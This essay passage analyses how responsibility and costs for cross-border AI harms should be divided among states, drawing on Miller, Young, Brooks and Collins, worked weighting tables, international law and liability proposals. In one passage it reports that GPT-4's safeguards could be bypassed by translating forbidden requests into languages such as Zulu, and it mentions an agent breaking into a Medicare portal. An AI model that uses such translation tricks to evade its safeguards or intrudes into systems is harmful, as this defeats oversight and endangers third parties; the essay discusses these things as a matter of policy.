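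This duty concerns how the industry treats its workers, and it would exist even if AI endangered nobody else. A Kenyan who labels data has a special claim to treatment for trauma that the work caused, but she has no stronger claim than her neighbour to protection from an engineered virus that threatens them both. Miller similarly suggests that Britain may owe protection to the interpreters who helped its troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, because they served it and are in danger as a result.

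The main difficulty with Young's model is that it doesn't settle how much each person must do. She thought responsibility should depend on people's power, their privilege, their interest in ending the injustice and their ability to act with others, but she left people to decide for themselves what was reasonable. Barry and Macdonald, in *How should we conceive of individual consumer responsibility to address labour injustices?*, reply that these criteria can point to different people. Poor shoppers may benefit most from cheap clothes made in sweatshops, while rich shoppers can more easily buy something else.

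The problem becomes serious once somebody has to pay. Suppose decent wages and counselling for 10,000 data labellers would cost an extra 60 million dollars a year. The developer, the outsourcing company, Kenya and the United States each decide that 10 million is a reasonable contribution. Their contributions fall 20 million short, and it is hard to show that any of them has failed to do its share.

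Barry and Macdonald also object that Young gives too little weight to the past. Under her model, an agent that ignored its responsibility for twenty years has no stronger duty to help than one that acted at once. They think she abandoned liability too quickly, partly because she assumed it requires the but-for test. They would instead extend liability and require companies to monitor their subcontractors, so that companies could not plead ignorance. This seems the better approach for an AI developer, which writes the contract and can find out how the workers live. Young's model is more useful for customers, whose individual purchases make almost no difference but who can press for better rules.

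Iwaki, in *Economic Misery, Ecological Unsustainability, and the Remedial Responsibility of the Global Affluent*, combines her approach with Miller's. Iwaki accepts that it is next to impossible to measure how much each person contributes to the world economy's injustices or gains from them, and therefore proposes a global democratic forum. Its members might agree that rich people have a special duty because of their connection to the problem, and then divide the work according to what each can do. For data labellers, a binding agreement among the main developers would be easier to achieve than global democracy. Voluntary schemes already exist in the clothing industry, but Barry and Macdonald say they generally fall far short of what is needed.

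Young's reluctance to blame would also be too lenient on governments that knowingly endanger foreigners. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that her model plays down the culpability of the American people, who collectively voted to continue the Iraq war by re-electing George W. Bush. A government that knows about a danger from AI and can reduce it is in a very different position from someone buying a shirt.

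### Does putting compatriots first excuse endangering foreigners?

A government might appeal to ties of community to justify doing less for foreigners. It has special duties to its own citizens, so it might claim that it should build powerful AI for their benefit even if this puts foreigners at risk.

Miller's own theory doesn't support this claim. He defends special duties to compatriots but also holds that we have duties to everyone, mainly not to harm them. The philosopher Thomas Pogge, whom Brooks quotes, adds that members of a political community can increase what they owe one another but can't decrease what they owe foreigners. A father may spend his savings on his own daughter's education rather than another child's, but he may not push the other child off a climbing frame to give his daughter a turn.

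Suppose the US government can protect either 1,000 Americans or 1,200 Peruvians from a danger it had no part in creating. It may reasonably choose the Americans. Now suppose that releasing a new American AI model would save 1,200 American lives by speeding up medical research, but would also cause 1,000 expected deaths in Peru. Although the release would save more people than it killed and would favour compatriots, it would be wrong if the Peruvians hadn't agreed to the risk, because the government would be sacrificing their lives to benefit its own citizens.

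The same distinction applies between foreigners. When the attacks came from a Chinese model, the United States could choose whether to help the Philippines or Indonesia based on its ties to each. If the danger came from an American model that the US government had allowed a company to release without proper tests, the United States would owe protection to both, despite its closer ties to the Philippines.

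Robert Goodin pointed out in 1988 that governments may do some things to their own citizens, such as conscripting them, that they may not do to foreigners. This suggests that a state should sometimes be more careful with foreigners' lives than with its own citizens'. Peruvians, unlike Americans, can't vote out a US government that takes too many risks with AI, so an American election can't make it acceptable to impose those risks on them.

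Davis offers a better argument for national partiality when lives are at stake. Critics say that if soldiers may favour their compatriots in war, an ordinary person may steer a runaway trolley away from a compatriot and towards a foreigner, which seems wrong. Davis replies that national ties matter in some contexts, including war, but not in others. A government might say the same about its race with a rival to build AI.

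But a race to build AI isn't a war, and Peru isn't taking part in it. Even in a war, a general may not destroy a village in a neutral country to save some of his own soldiers. A state that faces a real attack may have stronger reasons to defend its citizens, but these wouldn't justify a company releasing a chatbot early to win customers.

It can be difficult to tell whether a state or company is withholding help or imposing a risk. Researchers at Brown University found in 2023 that people could often get round GPT-4's safeguards by translating forbidden requests into languages such as Zulu. Suppose an American developer tests its next model thoroughly in English but not in Swahili, then sells it in Kenya. The developer is exposing Kenyans to a risk that it has chosen not to check. If it were offering free safety tests for somebody else's model, it could fairly say that it had given more help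 to English speakers, as a charity might choose to work in one country rather than another. But because it is selling its own model, it should test the model in Swahili first, or tell the Kenyan government what it hasn't tested and let the government decide whether to accept the risk.

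## How should the grounds be weighed when they point to different states?

The United States builds the most capable AI models, has made the most money from them and has the world's largest economy, so contribution, benefit and capacity all point to it. In other cases the grounds point to different states. A Chinese company might release a model without testing it, and criminals might use the model to attack hospitals in Kenya. Contribution would then point to China; benefit to the United States, if American investors owned most of the company; capacity to Norway, which has plenty of money to spare; and community to Britain, which ruled Kenya until 1963. All four governments could agree that somebody should protect the hospitals, yet each could say that one of the others should do it.

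Part of this disagreement disappears if we ask separately who should act and who should pay. Heyward notes that different principles can govern the two. Only China can order the company to fix its model, so China must do that whoever pays, but it is harder to decide who should pay.

### Miller's reliance on intuition

Miller thinks none of his connections always outweighs the others. In a passage from his 2007 book that Brooks quotes, he writes that "there is no algorithm" for settling conflicts between them, and that we have to rely on our intuitions about how important each is.

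The importance of a connection changes with the situation. When the teenagers in Collins's example drop a bookcase on a child's foot, all of them should lift it as hard as they can. It would be absurd to leave the lifting to Tim because he was the careless one. Once the child is free and the medical bill arrives, Tim's carelessness matters much more than anyone's strength. Likewise, if an AI agent is shutting down hospitals, any government that can cut it off should do so before states argue about who released it.

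A connection's importance also depends on its strength. In Collins's variation on the case of the injured mountaineer, his sister caused his fall only because the rocks were slippery and her shoes were worn, the two have been estranged for years, and she is only slightly stronger than the rest of the team. Each connection alone might be too weak to make her responsible, but together they could be enough. By the same reasoning, a state that contributed a little to a danger, gained a little from it and has a little money to spare might owe something that no single ground would have required.

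The right weights may also depend on how much the remedy costs. Collins suggests that a high cost may weaken a duty based on capacity more than one based on blame. Norway could hardly refuse to pay 10 million dollars to protect Kenyan hospitals, but it could reasonably refuse to pay 100 billion. If China's recklessness had caused 100 billion dollars of damage, China would have a much weaker excuse for refusing.

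Governments negotiating over billions of dollars, however, have more reason to deceive themselves and one another than mountaineers, who are friends, can all see what happened, and will probably have to climb together again. Gan, a political scientist, describes the same difficulty in sharing responsibility for refugees among states. Scholars have proposed several grounds without explaining how to weigh them, the grounds often point to different states, and a state can more easily obscure what it owes when there are several to choose from. A government that relies on its intuitions will probably favour the ground on which it owes least.

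### Can the state that caused the danger escape?

*Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities* (Brooks 2002) makes two objections to the theory Miller had published a year earlier. One is that, under the theory, a state could cause suffering abroad, be to blame for it and still owe no remedy. The other is that no international mechanism makes the state that owes a remedy provide it, or holds the state that did the harm to account.

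Miller's theory could let a state escape responsibility for a danger it is to blame for. Suppose that an American company's untested model endangers people in Peru. The theory lets us decide that Spain's wealth and historical ties to Peru outweigh the American contribution, so that Spain pays for American carelessness. Miller could reply that nobody sensible would weigh the connections like that, but the US government might, and he gives us no rule for correcting it. He could avoid the problem by adding that a state to blame for a danger always owes something, even when another state should act first. If Spain protected Peru's hospitals because it could get there sooner, the United States would still have to reimburse Spain.

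The lack of enforcement matters to Miller's theory as well as in practice, because he wants to find the responsible state so that somebody will relieve the suffering. A state that refuses may still owe the remedy, just as a debtor still owes money when nobody can make him pay, but identifying that state doesn't help the people of Peru. Choosing the most willing state instead would penalise Denmark for its decency and give every other government a reason to be uncooperative. We should decide who owes the remedy without asking who is willing, and then decide separately who should step in if that state refuses.

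Brooks suggested that an intermediate form of cosmopolitanism could overcome both difficulties. Cosmopolitans believe that people have equal moral standing whatever their nationality. That belief would make it harder for the United States to ignore people in Peru, but cosmopolitans also have to decide how much the United States and Spain should each pay.

### Brooks's two tiers

Brooks (2011), in *Rethinking Remedial Responsibilities*, proposed replacing Miller's procedure, which weighs all the connections together, with one that has two tiers. In a passage that Dzah quotes, Brooks calls it "nonsensical" to weigh a nation's other connections if it lacks the capacity to provide a remedy. On this reasoning, we use the first tier to identify which nations have that capacity, and the second to weigh the other connections, which help us choose among those nations.

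Dzah works out a similar procedure in more detail. A state has enough capacity if, roughly, it could help and still meet its own people's basic needs. We set aside the states that fail this test, then use our intuitions to weigh the other connections of those that pass. Dzah defends testing capacity first with the example of the six-year-old who scattered his toys over the living room. If he is too ill to clear them up, his parents can't sensibly tell him to do it, and they must ask one of his sisters if they want a tidy room.

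A lack of capacity should postpone or reduce a duty rather than cancel it. Dzah is right about the room, but the boy could still help with the washing-up when he is better. A state might also be able to do only part of the work. The government of a poor country where a company is training a dangerous model may be unable to pay for hospital generators in Peru, but it can still order the company to stop the training.

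Persson and Hedlund (2021), in *The future of AI in our hands?*, offer another reason not to treat capacity as fixed. In an early attempt to apply principles from climate ethics to AI, they use five (effectiveness, equality, desert, need and ability) to ask how far individuals, as citizens and consumers, are responsible for guiding the technology in a good direction. They conclude that ability matters whichever principle we prefer, but that if another principle assigns responsibility to people who cannot yet carry it, we must also help them become able to.

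Persson and Hedlund's point also applies to states, though they were not asking what states owe one another. Suppose India ought to test a dangerous model built in Bangalore but has too few people with the necessary skills. Under a strict two-tier procedure, India would drop out and Britain might have to test the model instead. It would be better for Britain to help India train its own testers so that India could take over the job.

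The two tiers also leave most of Miller's problem unsolved. They rule out billing a state that can't pay anything, but they don't settle how to divide the bill between the United States, which contributed more, and Norway, which could spare the money more easily, because both pass the first tier. Nor do they resolve Brooks's own earlier complaint about guilty states, since a guilty state escapes in the first tier if it is poor and might still escape in the second if it is rich.

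### Contribution first, with others filling the gaps

We could start with contribution instead of capacity. Caney and Baatz both do this for climate change, but Caney turns next to the wealthy and Baatz to those who benefited. Heyward explains that Caney excuses polluters if paying would push them into poverty. Baatz lets a beneficiary stop paying once the victim is fully compensated, once the beneficiary has no net gain left, or if paying more would leave the beneficiary without enough to live on.

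We could combine these two accounts for AI. If a reckless developer went bankrupt and its home state was too poor to pay, the investors who had sold their shares at a profit should contribute before Norwegian taxpayers who had gained nothing. If the investors' gains were too small, Norway and other rich states could cover the rest.

Putting contribution first has an advantage over Miller's approach, because a guilty state that can pay has to do so. It also gives governments a reason to make their companies more careful. But a strict order of priority can be too rigid. Suppose China contributed to a danger without being at fault and could pay the whole bill only by cutting its spending on rural clinics, while Norway could easily pay half. Under a strict order, Norway would pay nothing, because China could pay without anyone falling into poverty. It seems fairer for Norway to pay something.

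A strict order can also cause delay. Investigators might need two years to find out which company's model the criminals used, but the hospitals need protection now. A rich state or an international fund would have to pay in the meantime and collect from the contributors later.

The other way to combine the grounds is to give each a weight. Heyward mentions the Greenhouse Development Rights proposal, which uses a formula combining contribution and ability to divide the cost of dealing with climate change. The project later put a calculator online that lets users choose the weights. This makes clear how much depends on the weights, but it doesn't help users decide which to choose.

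### Splitting the bill by its sources

Collins's source-tracking rule for dividing a state's costs among its members also uses weights. It splits the costs first among the grounds and then among the members.

In her example, the teenagers' duty to the injured child comes from both wrongdoing and capacity, and wrongdoing counts twice as much. Two-thirds of the cost is therefore divided according to wrongdoing and one-third according to capacity. If the medical bill is 300 dollars, Tim pays all 200 dollars of the share for wrongdoing, because only he was careless. If Gareth, the poorest, has nothing to spare and the other four have equal savings, each of those four pays 25 dollars of the remaining 100. In total, Tim pays 225 dollars, Dawn, who was careful, pays 25, and Gareth pays nothing.

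Using this method to divide costs between states is an adaptation, and it raises a difficulty that is absent from the teenagers' case. The teenagers form a single group with a single duty, so we can ask how much of that duty comes from wrongdoing. China and Norway don't form a group, and China's duty to protect Kenyan hospitals might come almost entirely from contribution, and Norway's entirely from capacity.

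To apply one set of weights to both, we have to imagine the states as partners in a joint task and ask how much each ground should count in dividing the work. This is somewhat artificial, but close to what governments do when they negotiate the budget of a shared programme.

Collins considers whether the teenagers should pool the risk of accidents, as people do when they buy insurance. Dawn wears heavy shoes and cranes her neck to watch her feet on the stairs, so she has no reason to share the cost of Tim's stumbles. Tim would also have less reason to look where he was going if his friends helped to pay. Similarly, a state that makes its AI companies spend months on safety tests could fairly object to splitting every bill equally with a state that lets its companies skip them.

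### Four states and a bill of 100 billion dollars

An invented example shows how much the weights matter. A programme to protect hospitals and power grids from AI-assisted attacks costs 100 billion dollars, and four states must pay for it. State A has the leading AI companies. State B has smaller companies that take more risks. State C makes chips, and state D is rich but builds no leading models. The table gives each state's share of the contribution to the danger, the capacity to pay and the benefits.

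| Share of each ground (%) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Contribution | 50 | 35 | 15 | 0 |
| Capacity | 45 | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Benefit | 55 | 20 | 15 | 10 |

If we give contribution half the weight and capacity and benefit a quarter each, State A pays 0.5 × 50 + 0.25 × 45 + 0.25 × 55 = 50 billion dollars. If we instead give capacity 60% and the other two grounds 20% each, A pays 48 billion. The next table compares these results with those of the two priority rules. In the two-tier version, all four states have enough capacity to pass the first tier, and contribution and benefit count equally in the second.

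| Payment (billion dollars) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Contribution 50%, capacity 25%, benefit 25% | 50 | 27.5 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Contribution 20%, capacity 60%, benefit 20% | 48 | 23 | 15 | 14 |
| Contribution first | 50 | 35 | 15 | 0 |
| Two tiers | 52.5 | 27.5 | 15 | 5 |

When the weight moves from contribution to capacity, A's payment hardly changes, but D's nearly doubles. A weighted average always lies between the smallest and largest numbers in it, so A will pay between 45 and 55 billion dollars whatever the weights are, and C will always pay 15 billion. B could pay from 20 to 35 billion, and D from nothing to 20 billion.

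A owes at least 45 billion dollars on every ground, so it can't use philosophical disagreement as an excuse for delay. If each state paid the least that any ground requires of it, together they would raise 45 + 20 + 15 + 0, or 80 billion dollars. They could start the programme with that money and argue later about who owes the other 20 billion.

The same calculation also shows the problem with leaving each government to its own intuitions. A would favour capacity, because it then pays 45 billion dollars. B would favour capacity or benefit, and D would insist on contribution. Every government could cite a respectable principle, but the programme would still be 20 billion dollars short.

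Although the two-tier procedure puts capacity first, D pays less under it than under either set of weights, because capacity decides only whether D is eligible to pay, not how much it pays. If we also ignored benefit when setting the shares, D would pay nothing. Anyone who thinks rich bystanders should pay a large share therefore needs to give capacity a weight, not just first place in the procedure.

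All these weighted results also assume that the grounds add up, as the sister's reasons for helping her brother did. Adding seems better than multiplying contribution by capacity, which would excuse D completely and charge A much more than its share of any ground. Multiplying would fit the view that contributing creates a duty to pay only in so far as a state is able to. If we multiplied each state's contribution by its capacity and divided the bill in proportion to the results, A would pay about 71 billion dollars, B 22 billion, C 7 billion and D nothing.

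The numbers we put into the formula can matter more than the weights. Suppose investigators find that B's companies were far more reckless than previously known, so that B's share of the contribution is 60% and A's is 25%. With half of the weight on contribution, A's payment falls from 50 to 37.5 billion dollars and B's rises from 27.5 to 40 billion. A and B should therefore spend at least as much effort on measuring their contributions as on debating the weights. Real governments would need to do a lot of this measurement, because the available measures put China's share of the American and Chinese total anywhere between 8% and 79%.

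### When the main contributor is poor

A's payment is stable because A is the largest contributor, the richest state and the biggest beneficiary. Suppose instead A is poor. A small company there has copied most of the abilities of a leading model at low cost and removed the safeguards. Investors in B own most of the company, so most of the profit goes to B. Each state's contribution is the same as before, but its capacity and benefit have changed greatly.

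| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Contribution (%) | 50 | 35 | 15 | 0 |
| Capacity (%) | 10 | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Benefit (%) | 10 | 50 | 25 | 15 |
| Payment with weights of 50/25/25 (billion dollars) | 30 | 37.5 | 17.5 | 15 |
| Payment with weights of 20/60/20 (billion dollars) | 18 | 35 | 17 | 30 |

Depending on the choice of weights, A now pays either 30 or 18 billion dollars, and D pays either 15 or 30 billion. If each state paid only the least that any ground requires of it, together they would raise 55 billion of the 80 billion dollars, leaving 25 billion in dispute.

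A worse problem is that giving capacity more weight reduces A's bill but can't guarantee that A is able to pay it, because A's share of capacity only compares it with the other states. Suppose A can pay only 6 billion dollars before it has to cut food aid and clinics that its people need to survive. With half of the weight on contribution, it owes 30 billion, which is 24 billion more than it can pay. Even with most of the weight on capacity, it owes 18 billion, which is still 12 billion too much. We need a separate limit on what a poor state has to pay, as in Caney's account.

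That limit leaves 24 billion dollars for others to cover. If the other three states divide it by capacity, B pays 45.5 billion in total, C 21.5 billion and D 27 billion. If they divide it by contribution, B pays 54.3 billion, C 24.7 billion and D still 15 billion.

Dividing the shortfall by contribution would be unfair, because B and C have already paid for the danger they created, and the shortfall comes from what A did. B's investors have profited from A's company, so they should give up those profits first. The three states should then divide the rest of the shortfall according to capacity. Collins assigns the cost in much the same way when a state did wrong but none of its living members did.

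Even this solution has a serious weakness, because A pays 6 billion dollars whether its share of the contribution is 50% or 70%. The formula can still raise enough money to protect the hospitals, but A, which controls the main danger, no longer has a financial reason to make its company more careful.

A must therefore stop its company from offering the model without safeguards, which it can afford to do. If A lacks the staff to inspect the company, richer states should pay for inspectors. They should be more reluctant to pay A just for agreeing to stop the company, because such payments could encourage another poor state to invite in a reckless developer and then ask for money to make it leave.

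### Could experts supply the weights?

If governments can't be trusted to choose the weights, we might ask people who know more about AI and have less at stake. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report what 272 experts thought about 24 kinds of risk and who is responsible for dealing with them. The study ran for three rounds in late 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings with reasons, read one another's answers and can then revise their own.

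The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030 if governments and companies took no extra precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They rated developers of general-purpose AI, together with governments, regulators and standards bodies, as the most responsible for addressing the risks, and users and the general public as the most vulnerable.

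Saeri and colleagues point out that those most responsible are not the most exposed, so they have weaker incentives to act. This supports Brooks's worry that nothing ensures the responsible state will help.

However, we can't infer from the ratings how much weight each ground deserves, because the study's definition of responsibility combined capability (who can address a risk), obligation (who should address it) and causal influence (whose failure to act would let the harm happen). Two experts might give governments the same high rating for different reasons, one because governments allowed companies to race and the other because only governments can stop the race. Similarly, when State A is rich, it pays about 50 billion dollars under either set of weights, so someone who saw only the payment couldn't tell which set we had used.

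Two of the three parts also differ from the grounds that philosophers discuss. Obligation isn't a ground, because the grounds are meant to explain why someone has an obligation. Causal influence is closer to capacity than to contribution. If Norway were the only country that could pay for a vaccine in time, its failure to act would let people die, even though it had done nothing to create the virus. Benefit doesn't appear in the definition. The study's ratings were also for types of actor, so they don't show whether the United States government is more responsible than Ghana's.

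In a better survey, researchers could describe two equally rich states, only one of which built a dangerous system, and ask people to divide a bill of 100 dollars between them. They could then make the other state twice as rich and see how the answers changed. By varying one thing at a time, they could estimate how much weight people give to each ground. They would still have to ask whether those weights were right, but governments would have an estimate that none of them had chosen for its own advantage.

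Persson and Hedlund add a condition that any set of weights should meet. They argue that it makes little moral sense to give someone a responsibility without a corresponding influence over the matter. If D has to pay 14 billion dollars for protection against systems that A and B built, it should have a say in how the programme spends the money and how A and B test those systems. If A and B refuse to give D a say, they should bear more of the cost.

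The exposed states should also help choose the weights. In the example where A is rich, A and B pay least when capacity has all the weight, and C pays the same whatever the weights. If only the paying states voted, A and B could outvote D and shift 20 billion dollars of the bill to it, even though D is the only paying state that did nothing to create the danger. People in the exposed states have a reason to object, because the less A and B pay for the danger they create, the less reason they have to reduce it.

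## What would states owe in practice, and does international law already require any of it?

International law already holds states responsible for some dangers that begin on their territory and reach other countries, although no court would enforce a formula for weighing contribution, capacity and benefit.

### The duty to take care

In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur fumes from a private smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. Canada paid compensation, and in 1941 a tribunal held that no state may let anyone use its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another country. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) applied a similar idea in 1949, in a case about two British warships that had struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, with the loss of 44 sailors. Nobody proved who had laid the mines, but the court held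 that Albania must have known about them and should have warned the ships.

The resulting duty, which lawyers often call the no-harm rule, requires a state to exercise due diligence, meaning the care that a responsible government would take in the circumstances. The name is misleading, because a state can obey the rule and still be the source of harm. If the United States made a company test its model thoroughly and the model still helped criminals attack a hospital in Peru, the United States would have done what the rule requires. Under Miller's theory it might still owe something, since outcome responsibility doesn't depend on fault.

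The International Law Commission's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) set out in detail what this care involves. They cover lawful activities that risk significant harm abroad, including those with "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". They would therefore cover the project with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 5 million people, even if the two countries didn't share a border.

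Before such an activity goes ahead, the home state must assess the danger to people abroad and decide whether to authorise it. If the danger is significant, it must tell the governments likely to be affected, give them the technical information behind its assessment, and wait up to six months for their reply. Any of them can then ask for consultations. If these fail, the home state may still authorise the activity, as long as it takes the other countries' interests into account. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) make clear that an exposed state has no veto. The law therefore requires less than the ethics of risk, since a state can lawfully go ahead without the exposed country's agreement even when the danger is so large that doing so would be wrong.

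The articles also apply only to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The Commission wanted to leave out the effects of monetary and economic policy, so Filipino call-centre workers who lost their jobs to an American AI system would have no claim. Harm from an engineered virus would plainly count. Harm from a cyberattack that cut the power to an intensive care ward probably would too, because patients would die, but the theft of health records might not. Governments disagree about whether the duty of care covers computer attacks. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful attacks on computers, but called this a voluntary norm.

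The articles themselves are not binding either. Pemmaraju (2023), who was the Commission's special rapporteur on the subject, recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the UN General Assembly merely took note of them. The United Nations' web page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in July 2015, lists no treaty based on them. The basic duty of prevention still binds every state as customary law, which arises from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. It is much less certain that custom includes details such as the six-month wait.

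### What the climate opinion adds

On 23 July 2025 the ICJ gave an advisory opinion on what states must do about climate change. The court described the standard of due diligence as stringent because the threat is so serious. It said states must make suitable rules, keep up with the science, assess risks, consult other states and take precautions even when the science is uncertain. They must also regulate private companies, and a state could breach its duty by failing to limit those companies' emissions. The court mentioned fossil fuel licences and subsidies as possible examples of a breach.

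This approach avoids the effective control test from the Contras case. Under the climate opinion, the state's wrong is its failure to regulate, so nobody has to show that a company's emissions are the state's own act. If the same reasoning applies to AI, Peru would need to prove that the United States neglected to supervise a developer, but not that it directed one.

The court also made capacity part of the standard. It expects more from states with more money and technology, and expects a state's efforts to grow as its means do. The duty falls on a state because the activity takes place under its jurisdiction, and capacity determines only how much care is enough. China could hardly defend weak supervision of its AI companies by citing its poverty in 1992. Norway's wealth doesn't give it a duty under this rule to prevent harm from American models. Benefit has only a small role in the law.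 The Commission's articles mention it only as a factor for governments to weigh when they negotiate over an activity.

A state that breaches its duty must end the breach and make full reparation for the damage. The judges held that an injured state may claim against each responsible state separately, so a government can't avoid responsibility just because others contributed. But the claimant must show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the state's failure and the damage. If the damage involved a developer's own agent, the company's records might help establish that link. In a race between two countries, it would be much harder to show that one government's failure to require tests led to a particular attack.

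Extending this to AI is an inference, because the court was answering questions about the climate. An advisory opinion is also not binding. To get a binding judgment, Peru would need the other state to consent to the court's jurisdiction, and the two countries that matter most are unlikely to do so. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of that jurisdiction in 1985, during the dispute over the Contras, and the People's Republic of China has never given one.

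### Does the right to life require states to regulate AI?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI because AI might cause human extinction. They begin with the precautionary principle, which governments adopted at the Rio summit in 1992. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. In 2011 judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked the principle to due diligence, holding that states must act on "plausible indications of potential risks" from seabed mining.

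The second part of the argument rests on the human right to life. States must not only refrain from killing people but also protect them from private companies and from dangers that may never materialise. The European Court of Human Rights has applied this duty to rubbish tips and reservoirs. Druzin and colleagues conclude that a state must assess what its AI developers are doing, license and supervise them, and hold them to account if somebody dies. To show that the duty extends abroad, they cite a 2017 opinion in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said that states can be responsible for serious harm to people abroad caused by activities on their own territory.

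Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the first step is open to dispute. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general rule of law, and some scholars confine it to the environment. Druzin and colleagues would like developers to have to prove that their systems are safe, but concede that reversing the burden of proof in this way lacks enough international support. The ICJ declined to reverse the burden in 2010, in a case between Argentina and Uruguay over a pulp mill.

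Relying on the right to life is also a problem. Druzin and colleagues point out that the UN Human Rights Committee was willing to consider a threat 10 to 15 years away when islanders in the Torres Strait complained that Australia was failing to protect them from rising seas. But the committee didn't find that Australia had violated their right to life, partly because the government still had time to act. A state accused of neglecting a future danger from AI could argue that it has time to act too.

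The duty to people abroad is the weakest part of Druzin and colleagues' argument. The Inter-American opinion concerned environmental damage and interpreted a convention that neither the United States nor China has joined. China has never ratified the main UN treaty protecting the right to life, and the United States maintains that the treaty covers only people on its own territory. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to let six young people in Portugal bring a climate case against 32 other countries, because those countries had no jurisdiction over them. Druzin and colleagues can reply that the right to life is also customary law, which binds all states, but they would still have to show that customary law protects foreigners who never come under a state's control.

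Whether a state's human rights duties extend to people abroad may not matter for human extinction, because a government can't protect its own citizens from extinction without protecting everyone else. It matters more when the danger falls mainly abroad, for example on hospitals in Peru with old and badly protected computers. In that case, the no-harm rule gives Peru a better argument than human rights law does, because the rule was made for damage in other countries.

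### Who would pay, and when?

Due diligence doesn't cover losses that occur even though a state took proper care. The Commission's *2006 Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* (2006) addresses those losses. It says the home state should make operators of dangerous activities liable without proof of fault and require them to carry insurance. In suitable cases, the state should also set up an industry fund. If these sources aren't enough, it should make sure more money is available. Foreign victims should have remedies in the home state's courts that are as good as those available to its own people.

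This is close to putting contribution first and having others fill the gaps, starting with the home state. But nearly every sentence uses "should". In December 2006 the UN General Assembly took note of the *Principles on the allocation of loss in the case of transboundary harm* (2006) and commended them to governments, which are free to ignore them. The principles also define the operator as whoever is in command or control of the activity when the accident happens, which fits some AI badly. OpenAI was plainly in control of the agent that broke into the Medicare portal, but criminals who download an open-weight model take control of it from the developer. The principles do allow a state to make somebody else liable "where appropriate", and the developer would be the obvious choice.

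Several papers propose ways to pay for harm from AI or share its profits. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) examines how international schemes for nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries might be adapted. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making leading developers cover one another's unpaid damages. *Building an AI Superfund* (Frazier, 2024) borrows from a Vermont climate law. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2025), published by an Oxford institute, proposes spreading AI's gains more fairly.

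| | Who pays | Who receives | Trigger | Main ground | Reaches people abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-style layers (Tran) | The operator's insurer, then its state, then all member states | Victims in member states | Harm, without proof of fault | Contribution, then capacity | Yes, in member states |
| Shared residual liability (Friedman) | The other leading developers | Victims the responsible firm can't pay | A catastrophe costing more than the firm can pay | Contribution to risk | Only if domestic law lets them claim |
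| AI superfund (Frazier) | Developers and large corporate users | A US state government | Public costs traced to AI | Contribution | No |
| Benefit-sharing (Adan and colleagues) | Those with gains from AI | Mainly poorer countries | Gains, even without harm | Benefit | Yes |

Tran sets out what each model would involve but doesn't offer a finished scheme, and she thinks rivalry between governments makes a binding one unlikely for now. In the nuclear scheme used by many European countries, the operator's insurance pays the first 700 million euros, the operator's state pays the next 500 million, and all the member states together pay the last 300 million. Victims don't have to prove fault, and all claims go to the operator, so nobody has to work out whether a supplier was partly to blame.

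The last 300 million is also a real example of weighting. The current version of a supplementary treaty divides the cost among its members 65% by the power of their reactors and 35% by national income, so contribution counts for nearly twice as much as capacity. In the 100 billion dollar programme in which State A was rich, these weights would have A pay 48.25 billion, B 29.75 billion, C 15 billion and D, which builds no leading models, 7 billion. Governments that disagree about a great deal have therefore agreed on weights, though only for a small sum. The three layers together come to 1.5 billion euros, which would cover very little of a catastrophe that cost trillions.

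Tran also explains why AI is harder to fit into such a scheme than a nuclear reactor. A nuclear operator is a large company that controls a single site, whereas the firm deploying an AI model might be a start-up in Jakarta that has adapted an American model. If the scheme directed every claim to the start-up, victims would get almost nothing. Directing claims to the original developer would make more sense, because it can afford insurance and knows most about the model. The developer could then recover part of the cost from a careless customer.

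Tran also worries that governments would cover the losses while companies kept the profits. Covid vaccines seemed to justify public money because everyone gained when people took them quickly, but the quick release of a chatbot less obviously benefits everyone. Part of the answer may lie in the international scheme for vaccine injuries in poorer countries, which was initially financed by a charge of ten cents on each dose. A similar charge on the computing power developers use for training would make the industry pay into a fund before anyone was hurt.

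Friedman's plan deals with damage that would bankrupt a developer. If a firm caused 3 trillion dollars of damage and could pay only 1 trillion, the other leading developers would pay the remaining 2 trillion, each in proportion to its riskiness. A firm with a quarter of those developers' combined riskiness would owe 500 billion dollars, so it has a strong reason to find out whether its rivals are careless. Friedman would normally make the firm that caused the damage pay everything it has first, so that it couldn't take risks at the others' expense.

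Riskiness is hard to measure. Friedman suggests using computing power, model size and revenue from AI products, but none of these measures how careful a company is. A large developer that tests its models for months could owe more than a small, reckless one. Dawn would have the same complaint about paying for Tim's stumbles. A disaster would also probably reduce the value of every AI company at once, just when they had to pay.

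Friedman models his plan on the associations that protect American policyholders when an insurer fails, and he doesn't discuss victims abroad. A family in Kenya could benefit only if an American court accepted its claim against the first firm. Congress could make this possible by giving foreign victims the same rights as Americans, as the Commission's principles recommend. Chinese developers would still be outside the pool unless China joined it or passed a similar law.

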